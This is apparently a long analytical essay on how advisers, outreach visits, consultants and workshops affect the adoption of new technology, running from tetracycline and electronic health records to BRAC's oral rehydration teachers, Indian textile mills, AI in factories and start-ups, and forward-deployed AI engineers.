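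They then estimated the chance that a doctor who had not yet prescribed the drug would do so in a given month. When they left out marketing, the odds were two to three times higher for a doctor whose contacts had all adopted than for one whose contacts had not. They then added the number of advertising pages in three leading medical magazines, assuming that each page's effect faded by a quarter every month. The effect of colleagues was no longer statistically significant in any of four versions of the analysis, and in two it turned slightly negative. Lederle's advertising at its heaviest multiplied the odds by about 3.5. The number of adopters and the stock of advertising had risen together, so in a study that recorded only the adopters, the effect of advertising looked like the influence of colleagues.

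This result is also uncertain, because the advertising figure was the same for every doctor in a given month, so anything else that rose over those 17 months could be mistaken for an effect of advertising. Van den Bulte and Lilien also admit that their method could miss a modest influence from colleagues late in a doctor's decision. There is some evidence of this in the doctors' own accounts. About half had first heard of tetracycline from a salesman and only 10% from a colleague, but 28% named colleagues as their last source before adopting, against 5% for salesmen. Iowa's farmers reported a similar pattern for hybrid corn. Burt (1987), in *Social Contagion and Innovation*, had already concluded that copying was not the main force behind tetracycline's spread. In a later model of the same data, which allowed for conditions shared by doctors in the same city and month, colleagues again had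 an influence. The safest conclusion is that the famous study does not prove much about copying either way.

It does show how easily researchers can overlook intermediaries. The project began when Pfizer, a rival drug company, wanted to know whether to keep advertising in the *Journal*. The questionnaire therefore asked about company newsletters but not about ordinary magazine advertisements, and the researchers paid little attention to salesmen. Coleman later recalled that he never saw the four cities.

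The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If all the accountants in a town start using an AI assistant within a few weeks, they may be copying each other, or the same supplier may have called on all of them. An observer who sees no public training programme might conclude that the product needs no advisers, even though the supplier employs hundreds of them.

Even so, salesmen were only part of the reason doctors adopted tetracycline. Of the 121 doctors in the reanalysis, 105 had prescribed it by the end of the 17 months. The drug had fewer side effects than its rivals, cost patients the same and, unlike most AI products, required no change in how its users worked.

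### Visits from someone with nothing to sell

In the early 1980s Jerry Avorn and Stephen Soumerai of Harvard borrowed the salesman's method, sending pharmacists to doctors' offices to argue against drugs they thought doctors overused. Their randomised trial, published in 1983, covered more than 400 doctors in four American states. Doctors who were offered visits prescribed 14% less of these drugs than doctors who got no help. Printed material alone had no detectable effect.

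Educational outreach to health professionals is also called academic detailing, after the drug industry's term for a sales visit. *Educational outreach visits* (O'Brien, Rogers and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 69 studies with more than 15,000 health professionals. In the typical trial, visits raised the share of cases in which doctors followed the recommended practice by 5.6 percentage points. At that rate, doctors who would have chosen the right treatment for 60 of every 100 patients would choose it for about 66 after the visits.

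The effect on prescribing was small but consistent, with the middle half of results falling between 3.0 and 6.5 points. For other work, such as screening patients, the middle half ranged from 3.6 to 16 points, and O'Brien and colleagues could not explain the variation. Few trials compared one kind of visit with another, so there is little evidence on whether an adviser should see doctors singly or in groups. Cochrane EPOC, a group that summarises such reviews, warns that visits may not work in poorer countries if clinics lack clinical and managerial support.

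A gain of five or six points is worthwhile because a visit costs little and a doctor can change a prescription without asking anyone. Visitors see a doctor only occasionally, but software could give advice at every appointment by commenting on each decision as the doctor makes it. Clinics in Kenya have tried this with AI.

### Helping a clinic reorganise

A clinic that wants every diabetic patient to have a yearly eye test has to decide who checks the list, who phones the patient and what happens if the patient does not come. A practice facilitator helps the staff decide these things, usually over many visits. This is closer to organisational learning than what a pharmacist does in arguing about one drug.

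In a 2012 review, Bruce Baskerville, Clare Liddy and William Hogg combined 23 controlled studies of facilitation. Practices with a facilitator had 2.8 times the odds of adopting the recommended care. If 30% of practices would have adopted it without a facilitator, having one would raise that share to about 54%. The true effect is probably smaller, because the reviewers found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

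Facilitators achieved more when they tailored their help and spent more time on it, and less when each had more practices to look after. If a limited number of AI advisers had to serve a whole economy, spreading them across more firms would reach more people but might likewise help each of them less.

Remote advice could ease a shortage of advisers, but practices may not use it. *Implementation strategies for large scale quality improvement initiatives in primary care settings* describes a programme in Virginia that offered practices both in-person and remote facilitation. Practices valued the visits and wanted more of them, and used remote facilitators and web tools less. Some said the programme had made no difference to them. These are participants' opinions, which are weaker evidence than the trials.

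### Electronic records and the Regional Extension Centers

The closest parallel to AI is the American effort to move small medical practices from paper to electronic records. *The Health IT Regional Extension Center Program*, by Lynch, Kendall and colleagues, reports that only 13% of doctors working outside hospitals had even a basic electronic system in 2008. In 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act, which offered doctors money and advice.

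The government modelled its advice program on agricultural extension. It made 62 awards to 60 local organisations, including universities and consultancies, to run Regional Extension Centers, at a total cost of about $720 million. The centres concentrated on small practices, rural clinics and clinics for poorer patients. Their staff helped each practice choose an electronic records system, deal with the supplier, redesign its workflow and train everyone.

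After a starting grant, the government paid each centre by results, up to $5,000 for each doctor or nurse practitioner. It made one payment when the person enrolled, another when the practice began using electronic records, and a third when the practice reached "meaningful use", a government list of tasks to carry out with the records, such as sending prescriptions electronically.

By June 2013 the centres had enrolled 133,922 primary care providers in nearly 30,000 practices. The number of providers was well above the target of 100,000 and about 44% of the national total. The cost works out at roughly $5,400 a provider and $24,000 a practice. The cost per practice is about half the illustrative $50,000 for three months of an AI adviser's time.

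In 2010 hardly anyone understood both medicine and computing, so centres put together teams of nurses, practice managers and IT specialists. The centres found that doctors were most likely to trust people or groups they already knew, such as a respected colleague or a local medical society. Many centres brought together practices that used the same product, because no adviser could master all of the roughly 1,300 certified products.

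### Advice or subsidy?

Over the same period, American doctors took up electronic records quickly. By 2014 about three quarters reported using certified systems, according to ONC's *Regional Extension Centers*, an article from the federal office that ran the programme. The centres were not responsible for all of this increase, because doctors also had financial reasons to adopt. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, paid them up to $44,000 over five years for reaching "meaningful use" of the records, and Medicaid, the scheme for people on low incomes, paid up to $63,750 over six years. From 2015 Medicare also cut its payments to doctors who had not complied. In the terms of the probit model, these payments and penalties raised the return to adopting.

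American Institutes for Research's *Evaluation of the Regional Extension Center Program* (2016) tried to isolate the effect of advice by comparing primary care doctors who had enrolled with similar doctors who had not. Doctors in both groups could claim the subsidies. The figures below adjust for some differences between the groups, such as practice type and share of poorer patients.

| Outcome | Enrolled with a centre | Not enrolled |
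|---|---|---|
| Had their current electronic system by 2009 | 35% | 21% |
| Adopted later, among doctors without a system before | 89% | 58% |
| Used electronic records in 2014 | 95% | 69% |
| Received a payment for meaningful use by May 2014 | 68% | 12% |

Most doctors in the comparison group adopted electronic records without enrolling. The second row suggests that the centres added at most 31 points to adoption, but only if the two groups were otherwise alike, and the first row shows they were not. Doctors who later enrolled were already 14 points ahead in 2009, before the government made its first awards in February 2010. The practices keenest to adopt evidently sought out the centres, much as keen farmers seek out extension agents.

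The evaluators knew that this could bias their results, so they tried to correct for it by using the number of teaching doctors and medical-school hospitals in each county to predict who would enrol. They again found a large effect. That correction works only if a county's medical schools influenced adoption solely through the centres, which is hard to believe. The results could also be biased in the other direction, because a quarter of the doctors in the comparison group who had electronic records said that a centre had helped them.

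If the centres caused the whole 31-point gap, they would have raised adoption among all primary care providers by about 14 points, because they enrolled 44% of those providers. National adoption rose by roughly 60 points, although it was measured differently at the start and end. Money, better software and approaching penalties probably accounted for most of the rest.

Advice seems to have made more difference after a practice had bought its system. Among doctors who did not enrol, 69% used electronic records but only 12% had received a payment, compared with 95% and 68% of those who enrolled. Some of the others may not have wanted the money or qualified for it, and a 2012 government audit, cited by Healthcare Dive, found a smaller gap, with Medicare doctors who worked with a centre twice as likely to be paid. Still, the centres specialised in helping doctors through complicated rules, and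 the government paid them for each success.

Suppliers were the most common source of help. Among doctors with electronic records, 85% of those who had enrolled and 89% of those who had not said the company that sold the system had helped them. This comparison, too, was between practices with a public adviser and practices that mostly had a private one.

### Having records and using them well

Providers took much longer to reach meaningful use than to install electronic records. In mid-2013, after three years, 86% of the providers enrolled with a centre were using electronic records, but only 48% had met the meaningful use standard. *An Optimization Program to Help Practices Assess Data Quality and Workflow* (Jones, Talebi and colleagues, 2018) describes a programme in Ontario that still had to send consultants to help primary care providers use electronic records well, although more than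 80% of providers already had them.

Even the official standard gives little evidence of whether patients fared better. The American Institutes for Research evaluation compared how often doctors with electronic records used particular features.

| Routine use, among doctors with electronic records | Enrolled with a centre | Not enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported measures of care quality to the government | 83% | 73% |
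| Made lists of patients with a particular condition | 90% | 85% |
| Gave patients a summary after each visit | 94% | 89% |
| Exchanged secure messages with patients | 65% | 60% |

The gap in secure messages could be due to chance, and the other gaps are modest. About half of each group had found it difficult to redesign their work or train their staff. Among enrolled doctors, 74% thought that electronic records helped them give better care, against 80% of the others. The centres may have failed to make the change easier, or they may have recruited the practices that found it hardest. The evaluators could not tell which, because they had no figures from before the programme.

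The best evidence on patient care comes from New York City, where Andrew Ryan and colleagues studied 3,300 doctors in 600 practices in poor neighbourhoods. The city had offered these practices electronic records and advisers. Practices with little or no support showed no significant improvement after up to two years with electronic records, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians Need Technical Assistance to Improve Patient Care With EHRs*. Those that received at least eight visits did better on measures such as breast cancer screening, Fierce Healthcare reported. The gains were small, affected only a few measures and appeared only after a practice had used its system for at least nine months, according to a passage by Ryan's team in HealthExec's *Small practices need help to improve outcomes with EHRs*.

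Practices were not randomly assigned to receive eight visits, so those with more energetic managers may have asked for more. *Sustained Improvement in Clinical Preventive Service Delivery Among Independent Primary Care Practices* followed 151 practices in the same city programme and found that four measures, including blood pressure control, kept improving by several points a year for two years. How long a practice had used electronic records was the only characteristic that consistently explained how much it improved.

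Only 22 centres had secured money to continue after their federal grants ended, and staff left for hospitals and software suppliers as the grants ran down. Most people the evaluators interviewed thought that small practices could not or would not pay for the service, especially once the subsidies stopped. They feared that doctors who had reached the first stage of meaningful use would not go further without help. Practices were likely to keep their electronic records, since they had little reason to go back to paper, but it is much less certain that they kept improving how they used them.

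### Paying teachers for what mothers remembered

Bangladesh ran a much larger programme with simpler advice. Diarrhoea caused up to 30% of deaths among infants and children there, mostly through loss of water and salt. Oral rehydration replaces both with a drink of water, salt and sugar. The government distributed packets of the ingredients through clinics and pharmacies, but this largely failed, partly because few people used its clinics (Bridgespan, 2017).

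In 1980 the charity BRAC began sending women from house to house to teach mothers to make an oral rehydration drink themselves. *Using Oral Rehydration Therapy (ORT) in the Community* (2021) describes the program. Fewer than 5% of women could read, and village homes had no standard litre measure, so mothers learned to mix a three-finger pinch of salt and a fistful of raw sugar into half a litre of water. The teacher brought a measuring cup and scratched a line on one of the mother's pots to show how much water to add. BRAC cut the lesson from 17 points to 10 and then to 7, and a visit took about 20 minutes.

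BRAC paid teachers according to what mothers remembered. A supervisor picked a random tenth of the mothers each teacher had visited, and a monitor who had no contact with the teacher questioned them. The teacher earned 4 taka for a mother who could make the drink and answer six or seven of the seven points, 2 taka for four or five points, and 1 taka for two or three. The teacher earned nothing for a mother who could not make the drink.

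Suppose a teacher visits 200 mothers in a month and the monitor questions 20 of them. If ten earn the top grade, six the second, three the third and one fails, the average is 2.75 taka per mother and the teacher earns 550. If she improves her lessons until all 20 get the top grade, she earns 800. Rushing to see more mothers would not raise her pay if they forgot the lesson. Teachers began asking mothers to mix the drink in front of them, and suggested other improvements. Rewards for teaching also worked in Malawi's villages, but BRAC could check the skill directly, without waiting for a harvest.

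BRAC's teachers reached 12 million households over ten years. A teacher who saw ten mothers a day for 250 days a year would see 2,500 a year, so the program needed at least 4,800 teacher-years, or about 480 teachers at any time. BRAC could find them because it required only about ten years of schooling and trained them for five days, with a refresher course every three months.

More than 90% of mothers knew about the drink and could make it. Fifteen years after the first visit, about 70% still reported knowing and using it. Families used some form of oral rehydration in about half of all cases of diarrhoea, and in 82% of the more severe ones. These results cannot be attributed to the teachers alone, because there was no comparison group of villages and schools, newspapers and radio spread the same message. The World Bank (2015) reports that deaths before the age of five fell from 180 per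 1,000 births in the 1980s to 53 in 2011, and credits oral rehydration and later vaccination, but much else in Bangladesh also changed over those years.

### When advisers changed practice

The programmes differ most in how much they asked people to change.

| Help | What people had to change | Size of the change | Time it took | Whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outreach visits to doctors | Which drug or test they chose | Typically 5 to 6 points | A few visits | Unclear |
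| Practice facilitators | A clinic's routines | 2.8 times the odds of adopting | Usually many visits | Unclear |
| Regional Extension Centers | Records and office work | At most about 31 points, beside large subsidies | About half at meaningful use after three years | The records probably, further progress doubtful |
| New York's advisers | Care for patients, using the records | Small, on a few measures | At least nine months and eight visits | Gains continued for two years in one group |
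| BRAC | How a mother treats diarrhoea | Over 90% could make the drink | 20 minutes each, ten years for the country | About 70% after 15 years |

BRAC's lesson was short, cost mothers almost nothing to follow and was the same in every home. Doctors' offices had to work out many of the answers themselves, and their software, rules and staff differed from one practice to the next. Spending more time with each practice seems to have helped, so hurrying would probably reduce the benefit.

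The number of firms AI advisers could reach depends heavily on how many visits each firm needs. At two visits a day, the 6,000 advisers of the earlier estimate could see each of America's 6 million firms once in about two years, but visiting each firm eight times would take them nearly 17 years. A shortage of advisers hardly matters if AI in an ordinary firm is like oral rehydration, but if it is like electronic records, small firms could buy it quickly and still wait years for enough help to use it well.

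The American evidence partly supports both sides of the argument over returns. Most doctors adopted electronic records without enrolling for help once the government made it worthwhile, which fits the view that weak returns hold firms back. But New York's practices, which had the software, showed no measurable gain for patients without sustained help. A government subsidy alone could probably get small firms to buy AI.

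BRAC's method of payment would be harder to copy. It worked because a stranger could check in a few minutes whether a mother had learned to make the drink. An AI consultant's client could run a similar check by asking staff, some months later, to do a set task with the tool while the consultant is away. But such a test covers only tasks chosen in advance, and the American centres' experience shows the risk, because practices could satisfy the government's list without giving noticeably better care.

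## What advice, training and reorganisation do for firms

Researchers were unsure what the advice had achieved in most of the programmes for farmers and doctors, because harvests also depend on the weather and patients' health depends on much besides their doctor. A weaving mill is easier to study because its staff can count its cloth, faults and stopped looms every day.

### Free consulting in Indian textile mills

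In 2008 the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues hired an international consultancy to advise textile plants near Mumbai for free. The trial covered 28 plants belonging to 17 family-owned firms, which averaged about 270 employees each. The consultants recommended 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as servicing looms before they break down and clearing out old stock. Before the trial, 93% of the plants chosen for help recorded faults in their cloth, but only 29% checked the records daily and none had a standard way of acting on them.

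Both groups of plants got a month of diagnosis and a list of recommendations. The treated plants, whose firms the researchers had picked at random, then had a consultant for four more months to help carry out the recommendations. The trial therefore measured the added effect of help with implementation over advice alone.

| Share of the 38 practices in use | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
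| Plants with a diagnosis and four months of help | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Plants with a diagnosis only | 28% | 40% | 32% |

Bloom, Eifert and colleagues found in *Does Management Matter?* that productivity in the treated plants rose by 17% in the first year. The plants scrapped less cloth, kept less stock and had fewer idle looms. The researchers estimated that profits rose by about $325,000 a plant each year. Innovation Growth Lab puts the normal price of the consulting at around $250,000 a plant, so a firm paying in full would have recovered the cost in about nine months. That price is five times the illustrative $50,000 for an AI adviser in the earlier calculation, which assumed a stay of three months, while these consultants stayed for five.

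These figures suggest that firms sometimes ignore methods that would be profitable. The researchers concluded that the main barrier was a lack of information, because many owners did not know about the practices or doubted that they would help. But a written list of recommendations alone achieved only about a third as much as the list and a consultant together. Directors were sceptical at first, so the consultants often began with easy changes in one part of the factory and moved on when those had worked. Like the Iowa farmers who tried hybrid corn on a few acres, the directors wanted evidence from their own factories.

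The practices spread within firms but hardly at all between them. Directors of the treated firms copied the practices into other plants they owned, where the consultants had never worked, and use in those plants rose by 17.5 percentage points in two years. In more than 100 plants owned by other firms around Mumbai, use did not change on average between 2008 and 2011.

### What was left after eight years

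The researchers went back in 2017. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) reports that the treated plants had lost about 40% of their original gain and the other plants about 66% of their smaller one. The team had forecast a steeper decline, and two of its members had once worked for a leading consulting firm where people believed that such improvements last about three years. The average gap between the two groups shrank from 20 points to 14, but after adjusting for each plant's starting score it was about 20 points in both years.

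When treated plants dropped a practice, the reason was a new plant manager in well over half of cases. In some others, directors had become busy with other businesses. Plants tended to give up wall displays and daily meetings about faults, but none that had started preventive maintenance or a system for disposing of old stock gave it up.

By 2017, treated firms also ran about 50% more looms per worker than the comparison firms. The researchers could not afford to collect output data again, so they estimated that output per worker was 35% higher, based on the usual relationship between looms and output in 113 local firms. These long-run figures are all rough because the study had only 17 firms. The firms were among the largest 1% of Indian manufacturers. In two other trials, smaller firms that received lighter help gradually dropped the new practices over three years.

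The Indian results suggest that one good consulting project on AI can pay for itself quickly but still leave a firm dependent on whoever championed the change. An accountancy firm that relies on one enthusiastic office manager to keep its AI system in use could lose much of the benefit when that person leaves.

### When the staff have reason to object

Directors in Mumbai could order their plants to change. In Sialkot, Pakistan, where many of the world's footballs are made, workers told owners that a new method was no good, so owners who stood to gain from it did not adopt it.

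The economist David Atkin and his colleagues invented a way of cutting the panels of a ball that wasted less artificial leather, and they gave it to randomly chosen manufacturers. Nearly all the firms would have saved money by using it, yet 15 months later few were. Cutters earned a fixed sum per piece, and the new method slowed them down at first. A cutter who produced 10% fewer panels while learning lost 10% of his pay, while the owner kept the savings on leather. According to *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025), workers resisted by misinforming the owners.

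Atkin's team then ran a second trial, offering one cutter and one printer in each firm about a month's earnings if they could show the owner they had mastered the method. Adoption rose significantly. Any owner could have made this payment, which was tiny compared with the savings, but owners did not know they had a reason to.

An adviser who persuades only the owner may therefore achieve little. The staff who would use an AI tool often know best whether it works, and some may fear for their jobs. Merritt and colleagues tested how such fears affect managers. In November 2025 they showed about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain one of three two-minute videos, which presented evidence that AI raises productivity, evidence that it displaces workers, or neutral facts about AI companies.

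The video on job losses cut managers' intention to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two thirds of those who saw it scored below the average of the neutral group. The video on productivity made no difference on average, probably because over 70% of the managers already felt positive about AI. It did make managers whose teams used little AI more willing to promote it. Managers stated these intentions minutes after watching, and some may have forgotten the video by the next day. The results still suggest that most managers no longer need an adviser to tell them AI can be useful.

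### The productivity J-curve

Suppose a firm of 100 people sells £10 million of services a year, or £100,000 per person. It takes ten people off their usual work to redesign its processes around AI, and sales fall to £9 million. Measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten are doing valuable work that statisticians don't count as output. When they finish and return to their usual work, sales reach £11.5 million. Measured productivity then rises by 28% in a year, which is also misleading, because part of the rise is the return on the earlier work.

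Economists call this dip and rise the productivity J-curve, after its shape on a graph. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson set out the theory in 2021. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) cites earlier research finding that firms spend up to $10 on reorganisation and training for every dollar of visible technology.

In this example the firm's dip is mostly a measurement error, but a dip can also be a real loss if machines stand idle and staff make mistakes while they learn. The difference matters to a small firm, which can ignore a measurement error but may not survive two years of real losses.

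### AI in American factories

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for the J-curve inside individual businesses. They worked with the US Census Bureau to ask about AI in a compulsory survey of factories for 2021, covering about 28,500 plants. A second dataset followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017 and then tracked their growth to 2021. The AI they studied came before chatbots and included cameras that spot faulty products and software that predicts when a machine will fail. About 23% of plants used any of it in 2021.

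Plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher were 1.3% less productive than otherwise similar plants. Among firms followed over time, the same difference in AI use was associated with a fall in productivity of about 2% between 2012 and 2017. Stocks of half-finished goods rose with AI use and profits fell, so the productivity losses look real.

The researchers also report a far larger loss of 44%, but the method behind it is fragile. Plants whose managers did not name missing AI expertise as a barrier used slightly more AI than others, by 0.08 standard deviations, and their output per worker was about 6% lower. The method assumes that expertise affects output only through AI, so that AI caused the whole 6%, and then multiplies this loss by about 12 to estimate the effect of a full standard deviation of AI use. The effect of any other difference between the two groups would be multiplied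 by 12 as well. For example, a manager who has never thought about AI might not list missing expertise, and might also run a less productive plant.

McElheran and colleagues found that the answer made no difference to output in plants where it made no difference to AI use, which supports their method. They apply the 44% figure only to the roughly 3% of plants whose decision to adopt depended on expertise. The losses of 1 to 2% are a safer guide to the typical factory.

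The later gains were smaller than the name "J-curve" suggests. For each standard deviation of AI use in 2017, employment grew by an extra 0.8% over the next four years, sales by 0.5% and sales per worker by 0.3%. If the earlier loss was about 2%, the average firm had regained less than a fifth of its lost productivity by 2021, although the researchers measured productivity differently in the two periods. The growth figures leave out firms that closed. The researchers could not tell when each firm had adopted AI, so their data don't show how long the dip usually lasts.

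Age mattered most. The estimates imply that firms less than about 13 years old gained from AI even between 2012 and 2017, while older ones lost. In plants over 25 years old, roughly half of the loss came from abandoning good management habits, especially reviewing performance figures with ordinary workers and making sure everyone knew the production targets. The consultants in Mumbai had spent months teaching similar habits. An old factory that installs AI may therefore lose productive habits before the AI starts to help. Firms trying to expand into new markets lost less than others.

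When asked what had prevented or delayed AI use, 43% of plant managers named cost, 28% said they had no use for it in mind and 12% named a lack of expertise. The returns view fits the cost answer best. Having no use in mind could mean that AI had no use in the plant or that nobody there had found one.

### Encouraging employees in Denmark

The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers about chatbots in 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Their data covered about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers. Where employers encouraged chatbots, 83% of workers had used them, compared with 47% elsewhere.

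The encouragement may not have caused the whole difference, since employers probably encourage chatbots most where they are useful. But users saved only about 3% of their working time on average. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Danish employers evidently got many more people to use AI without changing the work much.

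The surveys predate agents that can finish a day-long task, so the savings may be larger now. But a faster tool still has to fit into the rest of the work. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Mert Demirer, one of the researchers, blames ways of working that firms designed before AI existed. He recommends smaller teams and more people on the steps that now cause delays, such as merging and releasing finished code.

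### 515 start-ups and the mapping problem

In *Mapping AI into Production*, a working paper from March 2026, Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning test whether firms gain more from AI if someone shows them where to use it. A firm does many connected jobs and AI could help with almost any of them, but the manager doesn't know where it would raise profits. They call this "the mapping problem".

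Managers usually start with the tasks in front of them, such as drafting emails. Speeding up one step may hardly shorten the whole process, as with the planning application for a warehouse. A firm that wants larger gains has to remove steps or change their order, much as factory owners had to rearrange their machines to get the full benefit of electricity.

The trial ran in autumn 2025 as part of the business school INSEAD's online programme for start-ups. The 515 start-ups had a median team of four people, and a little over half already had customers. Each received about $25,000 in credits for AI models and tools, and could attend a three-hour technical class each week on subjects such as building prototypes and setting up agents.

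A computer assigned the firms to two groups, and the main difference between them was a one-hour workshop each week. In the comparison group, 260 firms studied ordinary business skills, such as how to describe an ideal customer. The other 255 studied firms that had reorganised around AI, with diagrams of the work before and after. Buteau, in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, describes four of the examples:

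- Gamma, which makes presentation software, had one product manager releasing features without an engineering team.
- Ryz Labs built several versions of a product at once and tested them with users, where it would once have had to choose one.
- FazeShift automated all eight steps of chasing unpaid invoices. Clerks had previously carried information between the firm's programs by hand.
- Ranger sold software testing as a service and then automated its own work, which let it put off raising money.

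The firms that studied these examples did much better over the following weeks.

| Outcome | Firms shown the AI examples, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI found | 8.8 against 6.1, or 44% more |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of having paying customers | 11 percentage points, or 18%, higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside investment they said they needed | 39.5%, or about $220,000, lower |
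| Staff they wanted to hire | No difference |

The extra uses were mostly in product development and strategy. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one start-up that automated a chain of work from checking legal compliance to pricing bids. The start-up hired no technical staff and went from no revenue to $40,000 in ten weeks.

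This is the best evidence so far that firms with good AI tools and technical skills can still lack something that teaching supplies. Both groups had the same models and the same technical classes, so weak models or not knowing how to use them can't explain the gap. The workshops also didn't make AI cheaper or better. They took a few hours and gave a whole group of firms the same examples, so this kind of advice could reach far more firms than a consultant who spends five months in one factory.

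### How far the start-up result carries

The researchers registered their plan at the start of the programme, which limited their freedom to choose results afterwards. The plan, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), lists three main outcomes: the number of AI uses, an index of progress that includes having customers and revenue, and whether the firm was still operating six months after the programme. The most striking results, on the amount of revenue and the need for capital, were secondary outcomes. The workshops ended in mid-October 2025, so the working paper came out too early to include survival at six months.

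The revenue gain was also uneven, with the largest gains at the 90th percentile and above. In a hypothetical example with 100 firms in each group, 90 comparison firms earn $1,000 each and ten earn $21,000 each, for a total of $300,000. If the workshops only raised the top ten to $48,000 each, the total would be $570,000, or 1.9 times as much, even though 90 firms gained nothing. The real pattern was less extreme, and the 11-point rise in paying customers cannot have come from a few top firms. But an ordinary firm should not expect the workshops to double its revenue.

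Start-ups with more early success did not gain more than others, and neither did those whose founders had technical backgrounds, according to *The Mapping Problem*, a commentary on the paper by a reader, thinkingaides. In Kenya, by contrast, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that an AI business adviser helped strong businesses and hurt weak ones. The start-ups' result fits the idea that they did not know where to look, and a skilled programmer may not know this any better than anyone else.

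Some of the measures may overstate the workshops' benefits. Founders who had just spent weeks hearing about uses of AI were probably more likely to notice and report their own. Independent reviewers removed duplicates and invalid entries, but they could not find uses that the other group had forgotten to mention. The fall in capital needs was based on how much founders said they wanted to raise, after they had studied a company that put off raising money. Nobody measured the quality of the work. A start-up that replaces its designer with AI completes more tasks at first, but may learn only later whether customers like the design.

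A four-person start-up can also change how it works quickly, because it has no old software to connect, no compliance department and no long-established habits. McElheran and colleagues found that young firms gained from AI while older ones lost, so the same workshops might do less for an established insurer, or even cost it money for a few years. The start-ups had also chosen to join a programme about AI, so they were keener on it than most firms of their size.

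If old firms are slow to reorganise, new ones may spread the better methods by replacing them. *AI-Native Firms*, a working paper on start-ups that investors first backed between 2020 and 2024, found that those built around AI were 25% smaller than similar firms and had fewer managers and junior staff, but were worth about as much. Founders chose whether to build around AI, so other differences between the firms may explain some of these results. Still, the findings suggest that some firms now start with the structure that older ones would have to reorganise to reach. If so, the pace of change would depend partly on how fast new firms can win customers.

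### What 51 successes can show

The Enterprise AI Playbook, from Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, covers the larger organisations that the start-up trial leaves out. Between August 2025 and February 2026, Pereira and colleagues interviewed executives and project leaders about 51 uses of AI in 41 organisations. They included a project only if it had been in regular use for at least three months and had produced a gain the organisation could measure.

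One American logistics company received over 100,000 repair invoices a year by email, fax and telephone, and seven people worked full time processing them. Before AI could help, staff had to sort through about 750 invoice templates, most of them repetitive. Experienced employees then checked thousands of the AI's answers on top of their normal work and explained each mistake. The company's president reviewed progress every week. Two junior IT employees worked on the project from the start so that the company could run the system after the outside specialists left. A similar precaution could have helped the Mumbai mills, where the work often collapsed when one manager left.

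Across the 51 cases, people said 77% of their hardest problems were in managing change, cleaning up data and redesigning processes. In 61% of cases, the organisation had already failed with AI at least once. Similar projects took weeks in one company and years in another. Legal, personnel, risk and compliance departments were the most common source of resistance (35%), ahead of the people who would use the tool (23%).

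Pereira and colleagues conclude that the difference between firms "was never the AI model. It was always the organization." Their sample of successful projects cannot support so strong a claim. It excluded any project that failed because the model was not good enough, so the technology was bound to look like the easy part. Some of the failures that companies described may have come from weak models that have since improved, even if managers now blame their own approach.

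The same problem affects the report's advice. Suppose an active senior sponsor backed 90% of the successful projects. If sponsors also backed 90% of the failures, sponsorship made no difference, but if they backed only 40%, it might matter a great deal. Without failed projects to compare, nobody can tell which is true. Interviewees may also exaggerate the importance of leadership, since many of them were the leaders. Brynjolfsson co-founded a company that helps businesses identify and measure the benefits of AI, so he has a commercial interest in concluding that most of the difficulty lies in how firms use it.

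The cases also cannot show how often AI projects succeed, as Pereira and colleagues acknowledge. They quote a 2025 study from MIT's NANDA initiative that found no measurable financial gain from 95% of generative AI pilots. Nielsen, in *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, calls that study very weak. He says its 5% success rate covers only custom-built tools, and that it counted a pilot as a success only if it had a visible effect on profits within about six months, which is too soon for most large projects. The same study put the success rate at about 80% among companies that had piloted a general-purpose AI tool.

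Case studies are good evidence of the work a successful project can involve. The logistics company's staff had to correct answers, discard templates and learn to run the system, and a forecast that counted only installation time would have left out nearly all of that work. To find out how long such work usually takes, researchers would have to select firms when they start a project and follow them all, including those that give up.

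## Whether AI advisers are scarce and whether AI can replace them

Outside specialists helped the American logistics company set up its invoice system. In 2026 AI vendors began hiring such specialists in large numbers and sending them to work in customers' offices as forward-deployed engineers. If these engineers are scarce and slow to train, the shortage could hold back the spread of AI for years, but it would matter much less if AI could do their work.

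### What a forward-deployed engineer does

A forward-deployed engineer arrives after the customer has signed the contract and stays until the new system is in use, writing code inside the customer's own computer systems. Nazarova (2026), in *Forward deployed engineers*, contrasts the job with that of a solutions engineer, who helps to win the sale. She runs a firm that hires out forward-deployed engineers. The data company Palantir invented the title in 2011 and gave it to staff who were already doing the work. Until 2016 it had more of them than ordinary software engineers, according to Orosz (2025), in *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?*

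OpenAI (2026) describes a typical project. The engineers first study where AI would be worth most to the customer. They and the customer's managers and staff then choose a few pieces of work to start with. The engineers build and test a system for each one, connect it to the customer's data and controls, and put it into daily use.

Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) gives the example of a group of medical practices whose clinicians lose hours each day to paperwork, such as asking insurers to approve treatment in advance. Engineers would sit down with the clinicians and IT staff and build tools that fit the way they already work.

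Suppose the group starts with the insurance requests. The engineers collect 300 old requests, and the practice agrees that the AI agent must fill in 285 of them correctly before anyone relies on it. According to Nazarova, OpenAI's engineers use this kind of agreed test to decide when a system is ready. Once an agent is running, the customer-service company Sierra checks a sample of the agent's real conversations and turns every mistake into a test that later versions must pass. The engineers also decide which actions need a person's approval. The medical group might let the agent fill in forms but have a nurse handle appeals against refusals.

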